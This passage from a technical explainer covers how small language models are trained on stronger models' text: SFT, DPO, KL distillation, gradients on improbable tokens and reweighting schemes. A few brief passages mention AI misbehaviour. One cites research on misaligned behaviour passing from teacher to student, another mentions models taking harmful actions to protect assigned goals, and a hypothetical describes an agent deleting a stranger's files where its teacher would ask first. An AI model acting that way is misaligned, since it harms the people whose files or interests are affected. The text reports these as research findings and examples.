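# Training small models on text they find improbable, and what it shows about imitating stronger models

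## How a small model is trained on a stronger model's text

Language models write text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities that a neural network computes. The largest models are slow and expensive to run, so developers who want something cheaper often further train a smaller model on text that a larger one has written. This is a form of distillation, in which the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, describe such strong-to-weak distillation as especially prominent in current post-training, the stage after a model's long first training on general text (pretraining).

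Distillation has mostly been used to pass on abilities such as mathematics and programming, but developers also use it to pass on how a model should behave. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained one expert model for agentic work such as coding and web search and another for alignment, then merged the two by distillation. Behaviour may not pass from teacher to student the way programming does. Much of what a strong model writes is text a small model would almost never write, and training on such text can go wrong.

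### The probability of an answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that often runs past 100,000 entries. At each position the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, set out. These scores are logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

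$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probabilities add up to one, so raising a single logit raises that token's probability and lowers every other token's.

The model draws a token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

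$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal. A certain token has surprisal 0, and a token with probability 0.001 has surprisal 6.9.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, measured the probability that several models gave to the tokens of their own correct answers and found averages between 0.90 and 0.95. If every token in a 20-token answer has probability 0.93, the whole answer has probability $0.93^{20}$, or about 0.23, so the model would write exactly those words roughly one time in four. If two of the tokens instead have probability 0.001, the answer's probability drops to about 0.00000027, or once in 3.7 million attempts. Its log-probability falls from −1.5 to −15.1, of which the two improbable tokens contribute −13.8.

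Surprisal is often summarized as perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token. This average can hide how improbable a text is. In the example, perplexity rises only from 1.08 to 2.13, even though the model would practically never produce the text with the higher value. Looking at single tokens also helps because any long answer is improbable as a whole, including the model's own. A model's own writing is distinctive in having few surprising tokens. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that token perplexity in self-generated answers rarely exceeds 2, which corresponds to a probability of one half. "Improbable text" below means text to which the student, before training, gives low probability token by token.

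### Why a stronger model's text is improbable

Some of the surprising tokens state facts. If the teacher names a minor composer's birthplace and the student never learned it, the student's probability is spread over dozens of towns, and the right one gets very little.

Other improbable tokens belong to steps of reasoning that the student would not take. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) distinguish correct solutions from those that are also reachable, meaning that each step is a plausible continuation for the student. They had a teacher correct small models' wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The correction is hardest for the student right after its first error, where the text has to depart from the student's own reasoning. Later tokens follow a context that is already right, and the student gives them higher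 probability whichever correction the teacher wrote, so Zhu and colleagues score only the first eight sentences after the error. Improbable tokens are also concentrated in the hints that a tutor inserts into a worked solution. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the hints made up 3.5 to 4.6% of the training tokens but were six times less probable for the student than the surrounding text, and they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the initial training loss.

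Much of the rest of what the student finds improbable is the teacher's style. Students give low probability to a teacher's "hmm" and "wait", according to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), though such words contain little of the reasoning. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had a strong model rewrite the failed steps of small web-browsing agents. The rewrites had several times the perplexity of the student's own text, and up to ten times in the reasoning parts. The corrected actions, such as clicks, were much closer to what the student might have done and accounted for only a few percent of the loss. Ishmam and Marino note that the improbable passages mix style with content, so wording doesn't explain the whole gap.

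In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of capability tokens, such as code and numbers, from those of style tokens, such as "but" and "wait". Training the student Qwen3-8B on text from GPT-OSS-120B cut its score on OJBench, a programming benchmark, from 18.75% to 8.73%. When the student wrote the style passages and the teacher wrote the rest of the reasoning, the score rose to 25.43%. The student also wrote the final answers in that mixed text, but this probably explains only a small part of the gain, because the score reached just 12.50% when the teacher did all the reasoning and the student wrote only the final answer. Style seems to matter a great deal, at least for a student that already has an established way of reasoning.

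How improbable a text is depends on the model reading it as much as on the text. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), summaries by one 14-billion-parameter teacher had a perplexity of 19.3 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 9.7 for an 8-billion-parameter student from the same family. Discarding the improbable parts doesn't solve the problem because, as Sabbaghi and colleagues point out, they are often the examples a model needs to learn anything new.

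### Three ways to train on it

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of given answers. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_S(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training examples. With teacher-written answers this is distillation through text alone, and often nothing else is possible, since the strongest commercial models release their text but not their logits. Every token enters the sum on equal terms. In the 20-token example the two odd tokens supply over nine tenths of the loss, and they also get the largest push on their logits.

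Text that the student generates itself is called on-policy, and text from any other source, such as the teacher, is off-policy. A student trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake puts it in a context unlike those it trained on, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that errors can then cascade.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method (DPO for short) that trains on pairs of answers instead. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the loss is

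$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_S(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_S(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student, usually made just after a round of SFT. Each logarithm is the change in an answer's log-probability since that copy was made. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference between the two changes, scaled by $\beta$, to a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training the difference is zero, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the difference to 10 lowers the loss to 0.31. The constant $\beta$ comes from an objective that rewards preferred answers and penalizes the model for moving away from the reference, and a larger $\beta$ means a larger penalty. The gradient gives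 more weight to pairs that the model, relative to the reference, still orders wrongly.

The loss depends only on the gap. It falls when the preferred answer gains probability, but also when both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. Rafailov and colleagues sample both answers from the reference model, so the pairs start out on-policy. Developers can also take pairs from a fixed dataset. If a stronger model wrote the preferred answers, they may be very improbable for the student from the start.

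A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can use more than its words. At every position the teacher gives a whole distribution over possible next tokens, and the student can train to match it. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

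Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the teacher $\pi_T$ and student $\pi_S$ agree. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it is large when the student gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that tokens the student never produces add nothing to reverse KL, even if the teacher would produce them.

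Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the student 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Forward KL is then 1.57 and reverse KL is 0.62. If the student's probability for the second token falls to one in a million, and the first token takes up the difference, forward KL rises to 6.1 but reverse KL only rises to 0.68. Training on reverse KL therefore does little to teach the student tokens to which it gives almost no probability. Agarwal and colleagues warn of a drawback to forward KL, which is that a small student trying to cover everything the teacher might write can spread probability onto tokens the teacher would hardly ever use.

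SFT on teacher text is closely related to forward KL, but uses one sampled token at each position in place of the teacher's full distribution. The student can train on its own text or the teacher's with either direction of KL, and Piskorz and colleagues vary the two choices independently. In the usual on-policy method, the student generates the text and is trained on it with reverse KL. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) name Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers have used on-policy distillation.

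### Skills and values

A skill has transferred if the student answers more new problems correctly after training than it did before. For code and most mathematics, a program can check the answers.

Here, a value is a stable tendency in how a model decides when aims conflict. For example, an agent may have to choose between finishing its task on time and leaving a stranger's files intact. Its choices across many such cases, including unfamiliar ones, reveal its values. This definition follows the psychological tradition that *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) draws on, in which values are fairly stable priorities that choices and trade-offs reveal more authentically than declarations do. Researchers need something they can count, so they measure dispositions, which are tendencies in a model's choices, such as avoiding harm even when this hinders its task.

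A single score rarely captures a disposition. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both rates are needed because a model could reach 100% on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing.

How a model is asked about its values also changes its answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that a model's priorities are hard to infer without a trade-off between two good things, such as honesty and helpfulness, but that forcing a choice between two options makes the result sensitive to framing. In earlier work that it cites, models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values once they no longer had to pick one of two options. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) similarly concludes from the literature that models show structured priorities,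 but that these depend on the method of elicitation. Its own experiments therefore keep the conflict fixed while varying the format from a one-token answer to many turns of tool use. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's advice reflects the values it states. The model first states which of ten basic values advice to a user should encourage, then writes the advice.

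Unfamiliar cases test a model most severely. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared models with lay people. The models generally did better on standard ethical vignettes, according to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Several models did significantly worse than the humans on new scenarios that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones. The standard vignettes may have helped the models by pointing out what mattered. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind on how to test for this ability, distinguishes moral performance (acceptable outputs) from moral competence (acceptable outputs that rest on the morally relevant considerations). He argues in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026) that familiar test questions can't be used to distinguish the two, because the questions and the commentary on them were already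 in the models' training data.

A student trained by imitation is an extreme case of May's problem. It has trained on thousands of the teacher's verdicts in the teacher's own phrasing, so it will probably reproduce them on similar dilemmas even if it would decide an unfamiliar one differently. Imitation fails in known ways where the text is improbable, and it may also fail when developers use it to teach values. The tokens that settle a decision may be few and add little to the loss, like the click in Ishmam and Marino's rewrites, while most of the loss comes from the teacher's wording around them. The student could then learn a cautious model's phrasing but little of its caution. But a disposition might be easier to copy than a proof, since declining a request takes no ability that a small model lacks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested whether misaligned behaviour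 passes from teacher to student, using three kinds of training on the same data. The behaviour transferred more strongly through the two that use the teacher's probabilities than through SFT on its text.

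## The gradient on a token the model finds improbable

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens to which the student assigns the lowest probability. It trains by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The effect on an improbable token is easier to see at a single position in the text, if we suppose that training adjusts the logits directly.

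### One step on four tokens

If the teacher's next token is $y$, the loss at this position is $-\log \pi(y)$, which the softmax formula turns into $-z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = y]$$

The second term is 1 for the teacher's token and 0 for every other token. The gradient is therefore the student's predicted distribution minus a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on $y$. A training step of size $\eta$ moves the logits against the gradient, so the target's logit rises by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the target's current probability, and every other logit falls by $\eta$ times that token's own probability. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that this correction is strongest where the training text is hardest to trust, because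 a surprising token may be valuable information or noise.

A small step changes the target's log-probability by approximately

$$\Delta \log p \approx \eta\left[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{v \neq y} \pi(v)^2\right]$$

which is largest when $p$ is near 0. But a small change in $p$ is $p$ times the change in $\log p$. The sum in the brackets is never larger than $(1-p)^2$, so $p$ itself changes by between one and two times $\eta\,p(1-p)^2$. The expression $p(1-p)^2$ peaks at 0.148, when $p$ is one third, and is only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. A very improbable token gets the biggest gain in log-probability and almost no gain in probability.

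Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the teacher wrote the least likely one, D. A step of size 1 gives:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.766 |
| B | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.137 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.041 |
| D (target) | 0.01 | +0.99 | 0.056 |

D becomes more than five times as likely, but its probability rises by less than 0.05. Token A's probability falls by 0.134, and about two thirds of that goes to B and C, neither of which is the target. The step lowers A's logit by 0.90 and barely changes theirs, so their probabilities rise when the softmax rescales the total to one. With a much smaller step, their share of the probability A loses is closer to four fifths.

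The model eventually learns the token with more steps. D's probability reaches 0.22 after the second step and 0.48 after the third, while B's climbs to 0.18 before it starts to fall. A student trained on such a token only a few times could stop partway, with its old preference weakened and much of the probability on tokens that neither it nor the teacher favoured.

The result is quite different if the student already considers the target plausible. Starting from probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, with the second token as the target, the same step raises the target to 0.57. The others fall to 0.30, 0.085 and 0.045. (A much smaller step would raise the last two very slightly, but nearly all the probability would still move from the first token to the second.)

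These examples show only the direction in which the gradient moves the logits. A real model computes the logits at every position from the same weights, so a training step that raises one token's probability in one context also changes predictions in other contexts, including ones unrelated to the training text.

### A reward that grows as the answer gets rarer

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its score, or reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT gradient can take the same form. For a prompt $x$ with demonstrated answer $y^*$,

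$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The average on the right is over answers the student writes itself. The demonstrated answer gets a reward of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$, and every other answer gets zero. In the earlier example of two 20-token answers, the reward would be about 4 for the familiar answer and about 3.7 million for the one with two odd tokens.

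Wu and colleagues blame this factor for much of SFT's poor generalization. They argue that it makes the gradient disproportionately large on improbable answers, so the student overfits to rare exact matches. The size of the reward is somewhat misleading, though, because it exactly offsets how rarely the student would write that answer. On the logits at any one position, the squared length of the gradient never exceeds 2. Interpreting SFT in terms of reward does show how it differs from RL, since SFT trains the student on an answer that RL would almost never encounter.

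RL, by contrast, mostly raises the probability of tokens the model already found plausible. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where a model's predictions had changed a lot during RL. Under one training recipe, only about 5% of the tokens that became the most likely had started with a probability below 0.01, and under another almost none had.

### Confident conflicts

A low probability can mean two things. The student may have no firm expectation, with its probability spread over many tokens, or it may strongly expect a different token. Entropy distinguishes them:

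$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The first example above, with 0.90 on one token, has an entropy of 0.41, and the second has 1.07. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a position with low entropy and a low-probability target a "confident conflict". Their example is a model that assigns high probability to "ball" but is trained to produce "truncated icosahedron".

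When they plotted probability against entropy, text from outside the model had a distinct cluster of confident conflicts, while the model's own text had hardly any. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) found the same contrast with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, even though both were Qwen3 models. Both papers plot the contrast but don't give a percentage. The closest count is in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where student and teacher disagreed at 2.11 million of 15.17 million positions (about 14%) in teacher-written text. That count includes positions where the student was merely unsure, so confident conflicts are probably rarer. Most runs of disagreement lasted only one or two tokens.

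Many of the conflicts look trivial. Diao and colleagues found that they were mostly specific names, rare technical terms and noise. *Learning What to Imitate* examined mathematical solutions, where the conflicts were often spaces, line breaks, digits and typesetting commands.

Tokens that the model confidently finds improbable seem to cause much of the forgetting in SFT, where a model's general abilities decline as it learns a new task. Diao and colleagues removed from the loss every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, and the forgetting nearly disappeared. They attribute the forgetting to these tokens' very large gradients, which overwrite what the model had learned. On the logits, though, the gradient is at most about 1.4 times as long as for an equally improbable token in a context where the model is unsure. A bigger difference is that nearly all the downward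 push lands on one logit, the one that earlier training had raised highest. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesises that the model can learn likely tokens with very small weight changes, while unlikely ones require changes in directions that disrupt its earlier behaviour. *Learning What to Imitate* cautions that entropy may only be a proxy for whichever updates cause the harm.

### Turning down the push

If improbable tokens cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to multiply each token's loss by a weight that is small for those tokens. Wu and colleagues use the student's current probability for the token as the weight. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the $1/p$ in the reward interpretation of SFT, so every demonstrated token has a reward of 1. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the gradient is $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$. DFT therefore maximizes the token's probability instead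 of its log-probability, which SFT maximizes. In the four-token example, one DFT step would move D from 0.0100 to 0.0102.

DFT did well in its first tests. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT added 2.09 points to a starting average of 15.92, and DFT added 15.66. On the harder Olympiad problems, SFT lowered the score from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. DFT's advantage over SFT was 13.5 points for both Qwen2.5-Math models but only 1.4 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started with an average of 1.19. DFT may help most when a model can already solve the problems but does so unreliably.

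Diao and colleagues weight by entropy instead. They compute the entropy over the student's 20 likeliest tokens and divide by its maximum, $\ln 20$, to get a weight between 0 and 1. A token that is improbable because the student is unsure keeps most of its weight, and a confident conflict loses most of it. In their main experiment, three students learned from 19,000 correct solutions by a 235-billion-parameter teacher. Each cell below gives the average mathematics score, then the average on three general benchmarks:

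| Student | Before training | SFT | DFT | Entropy weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 63.5 / 78.1 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 36.4 / 68.2 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 65.5 / 83.7 |

Entropy weighting kept nearly all of SFT's gain in mathematics and reduced performance on other tasks much less. DFT improved mathematics less than SFT in all three student models, and left the smallest worse at it than before training. In the other two, it also reduced performance on other tasks more than SFT did.

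Entropy weighting has not helped in every experiment. When *Learning What to Imitate* applied it to the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student scored 33.8 on instruction following, compared with 38.8 after ordinary SFT on the same kind of teacher text. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge were about the same with either method.

Sabbaghi and colleagues derive their weights from a different question: which tokens teach the most if the student may move only a limited distance from where it started? Ideally, a token's weight would depend on how much likelier the expert finds it than the student does. The expert's probabilities are usually unavailable, so their method, InfoSFT, replaces them with a constant, 0.93, based on the confidence that models show in their own correct answers:

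$$w(p) = p\left[\log\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. The weight is largest when $p$ is about 0.57. It is zero above 0.93, where there is little left to learn, and shrinks towards zero for extremely unlikely tokens. InfoSFT outperformed both SFT and DFT in mathematics on all three models that Sabbaghi and colleagues tested.

The three rules treat the two examples from the start of this section quite differently:

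| Method | Weight when the target has probability 0.01 | Weight when it has 0.30 | First weight as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Entropy weighting | 0.14 | 0.36 | 38% |
| InfoSFT | 0.07 | 1.03 | 7% |

The last column matters most, since a developer can make up for small weights overall by taking larger steps. InfoSFT gives the improbable token about twice the relative weight that DFT does, but that weight is still very small.

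Another option is to change the text. *Learning What to Imitate* draws each token from a mixture of the student's and the teacher's predictions, giving the teacher a larger share when the student's entropy is higher, and then trains the student on the result with ordinary SFT. Where the student is confident, the text usually follows its own choice, which keeps out most tokens that conflict with a confident prediction. Text from a mixture that multiplies the two sets of probabilities gave better results than the teacher's text and about the same results as the student's own. Accuracy on the hard AIME 2024 competition problems was 11.5%, against 8.7% with the teacher's text and 11.1% with the student's own, and the score for following instructions was 42.0, against 38.8 and 41.7. The mixture's clearest advantage over the student's own text was in the share of AIME problems solved at least once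 in 64 attempts, which was 50% compared with 42%.

### Avoiding the damage by declining the lesson

A weight near zero protects the student from a bad token, but it also prevents the student from learning a good one. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, make the point exact. Multiplying a token's loss by $w$ has the same effect on the logits as replacing the one-hot target with

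$$Q = w\,\mathbf{1}_y + (1-w)\,\pi$$

where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the one-hot target and $\pi$ is the student's own current prediction. Under DFT, token D in the four-token example has a weight of 0.01, so the student trains towards a distribution that gives D a probability of 0.0199 and leaves A at 0.891. As $p$ approaches zero, the target becomes whatever the student already predicts.

The weighting also reinforces itself, because training changes the probabilities that set the weights. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, trained a model with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked the tokens of 64 other answers, sorted into five groups by their original probability. The groups that started highest quickly approached a probability of 1, and the lowest fell towards zero. Ordinary SFT produced a weaker version of the same drift. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves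 that if one token is the most common continuation in the data, DFT eventually gives it all the probability. For example, if the training text continues a sentence with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, SFT would learn those proportions, while DFT would end up giving the first word a probability of 1.

How much this matters depends on what the improbable tokens are. *ProFit* (2026) found that they are mostly trivial wording and concludes that training can leave them out. *PG-SFT* (2026) found that in the traces of software agents they are a mix of stylistic preferences and key decisions. The tokens DFT weighted most were usually dispensable words or fixed parts of the format. A model trained with DFT solved 40 tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, down from 54 before training.

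Wang and colleagues tested the value of improbable tokens more directly, by training LLaMA-2-7B on only half of the tokens in medical answers. The model averaged 31.4% on three medical tests before fine-tuning and 33.4% after ordinary SFT. It averaged 27.3% when trained on only the more probable half of the tokens, and 33.8% when trained on only the less probable half. At least for medical facts, the model learned nothing useful from the more probable tokens and could match SFT without them.

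*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) helps reconcile these findings with DFT's early successes. In controlled tests on synthetic data, DFT beat SFT when the data were too difficult for the amount available, where SFT overfits. DFT's emphasis on easy tokens helped there, but it also limited how well DFT could fit very complex data. Giving hard tokens less weight is therefore sometimes better, particularly if the student couldn't have learned them from so few examples anyway.

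Entropy doesn't settle which tokens to keep either. To keep the model's answers varied, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) leaves out the high-entropy tokens that Diao and colleagues favour. In the medical experiment, though, training on the high-entropy half gave 31.0% and training on the low-entropy half only 24.3%, which supports Diao and colleagues' choice. But when they discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy outright, Qwen3-4B scored 65.6 in mathematics, below its score before training. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the student needs. The evidence for this is weakened because the discarded tokens also included many that the student had confidently predicted correctly.

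Difficulty can be a reason to train harder when it is the question, rather than a single token, that the student finds difficult. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the student attempt each question twice, then weights the whole demonstrated answer by the student's failure rate. The answer gets full weight if both attempts fail and no weight if both succeed. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after SFT and 57.4% after training with these weights. All tokens within an answer still have equal weight, so the method doesn't reduce the weight of improbable ones.

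To stop the weights from drifting, Wang and colleagues propose PriFT, which takes them from a frozen copy of the student made before training. This one change to DFT's rule raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 points. But a token that was improbable at the start keeps a tiny weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can suppress the updates a student needs in an unfamiliar field, and they offer a second version that selects tokens by their rank among the student's predictions, so that a well-ranked token counts even if its probability is modest. In the medical experiment, weighting by the frozen probabilities gave 35.8%, and training only on the half of the tokens to which the frozen copy gave lower probabilities gave 35.7%. These two rules are nearly opposite but did about equally well, which suggests that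 the choice of tokens may matter less than keeping that choice stable.

None of the weights above is negative, so none can make a demonstrated token less likely, as preference training does with rejected answers, or undo something the student has already learned. Li and colleagues' method, SCALE, makes its adjustments after training. It first completes ordinary SFT at full strength and freezes the result. It then learns small controls that can weaken, reverse or amplify each part of the change, depending on what makes the model's predictions more certain. Its average scores in mathematics were 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT's on three models. The controls are learned without access to the right answer, so the method relies on the trained model being right more often than wrong where it is certain.

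Xie and colleagues fill the gap with the teacher's probabilities, so their method works only if the developer has them. They keep DFT's weight on the demonstrated token but replace the student's prediction in the rest of the target with a blend of student and teacher. Suppose the teacher gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.80, and the blend counts student and teacher equally. The target for D is then 0.27 instead of 0.02. The student is again trained towards the improbable token, without having to abandon its other options entirely. This method outperformed the others in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested.

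Without such help, the weights work only if the student's confidence is worth preserving. Diao and colleagues say that their weights are unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and would also preserve a model's confident errors. The same would apply to a disposition. Suppose a student confidently runs a command that deletes a stranger's files, where the teacher would stop and ask. The student finds the teacher's first token improbable and has low entropy, so the position is a confident conflict. DFT and entropy weighting would both give the teacher's caution little weight, while ordinary SFT would train on it at full weight.

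## Pushing down an answer the model already finds unlikely

Preference training with DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer in each pair, and reinforcement learning does the same to answers that score badly. If the model was already very unlikely to write such an answer, there is little probability to take from it, so the update mostly moves probability from other answers to the one the model already finds most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect.

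### The four tokens again

To lower a token's log-probability, training reverses the SFT step, so the rejected token's logit falls and all the others rise. The table applies a step of size 1 to the four tokens from the previous section, first with D as the rejected token and then with A:

| Token | Probability before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.885 |
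| B | 0.07 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008, yet A's probability rises by 0.057. About two thirds of that gain comes from B, which is unrelated to the rejected answer. The step raises A's logit by 0.90 and B's by only 0.07, so B's probability falls when the softmax rescales the total to one. After two more such steps, A has a probability of 0.994 and B has 0.005. Pushing down A instead lowers its logit slightly and raises the others slightly, so the other three answers all gain probability.

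For a small step, a token $i$ other than the rejected token $y^-$ gains probability only if

$$\pi(i) + \pi(y^-) > \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

The sum on the right is close to 1 for a confident model and close to 0 for one that spreads its probability widely. Here it is 0.815. The left side for B is 0.08 when D is rejected, so B's probability falls, but 0.97 when A is rejected, so it rises. If all tokens start out equally likely, the left side is twice the right, and every token except the rejected one gains probability.

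Ren and Sutherland prove that, for any starting probabilities, the rejected token loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens gains. They also describe three tendencies that aren't guaranteed. Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and the effect tends to be stronger when the model's predictions are more peaked or when the rejected token is less likely. When they pushed down the top class in a simulated classifier that favoured seven of its 50 classes, the probability went to three of the other favoured classes. When they instead pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class rose and even the other favoured classes fell sharply.

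Nothing in the gradient on the logits stops the downward push once the rejected token has become rare. In SFT, the upward push on a token fades as the token becomes likely, but a downward push approaches full strength as the token's probability approaches zero. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, but this reduces the push only slowly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability hasn't changed since the reference copy was made, and the rejected answer's has fallen by 10. The rejected answer is then 22,000 times less likely than it was, but DPO's weight on the pair is still 54% of its initial value.

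### How one example changes other predictions

The four tokens share one position in one text. To follow the effect of a training step on other texts, Ren and Sutherland split it into three factors. If the model trains on example $x_u$ with target $y_u$, its log-probabilities for some other input $x_o$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

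The error signal $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example's logits, which the previous section gave for SFT.

The matrix $\mathcal{K}$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar $x_o$ and $x_u$ are to the model. It is the product of the derivatives of the logits for $x_o$ and those for $x_u$ with respect to the weights, so it is large when the same weights affect both predictions in similar ways. Ren and Sutherland give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike.

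The remaining factor, $\mathcal{A} = I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, depends only on what the model currently predicts for $x_o$. It turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. This subtraction causes squeezing. If the most likely token's logit rises a lot, the average change is large, and tokens whose logits rose by less than the average lose probability.

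In a longer text, each $x$ includes all the tokens so far, and the effects of the separate positions add up. For DPO, the product $\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$ becomes a difference between two such products, one for the preferred answer and one for the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{K}(x_o, x^+)\,\mathcal{G}^+ - \mathcal{K}(x_o, x^-)\,\mathcal{G}^-$$

Texts similar to the preferred answer should therefore be pulled up along with it, and texts similar to the rejected answer pushed down.

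### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of answer, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to other questions, an unrelated English sentence, and the preferred answer with its words shuffled. They measured the average log-probability of each kind every 25 updates.

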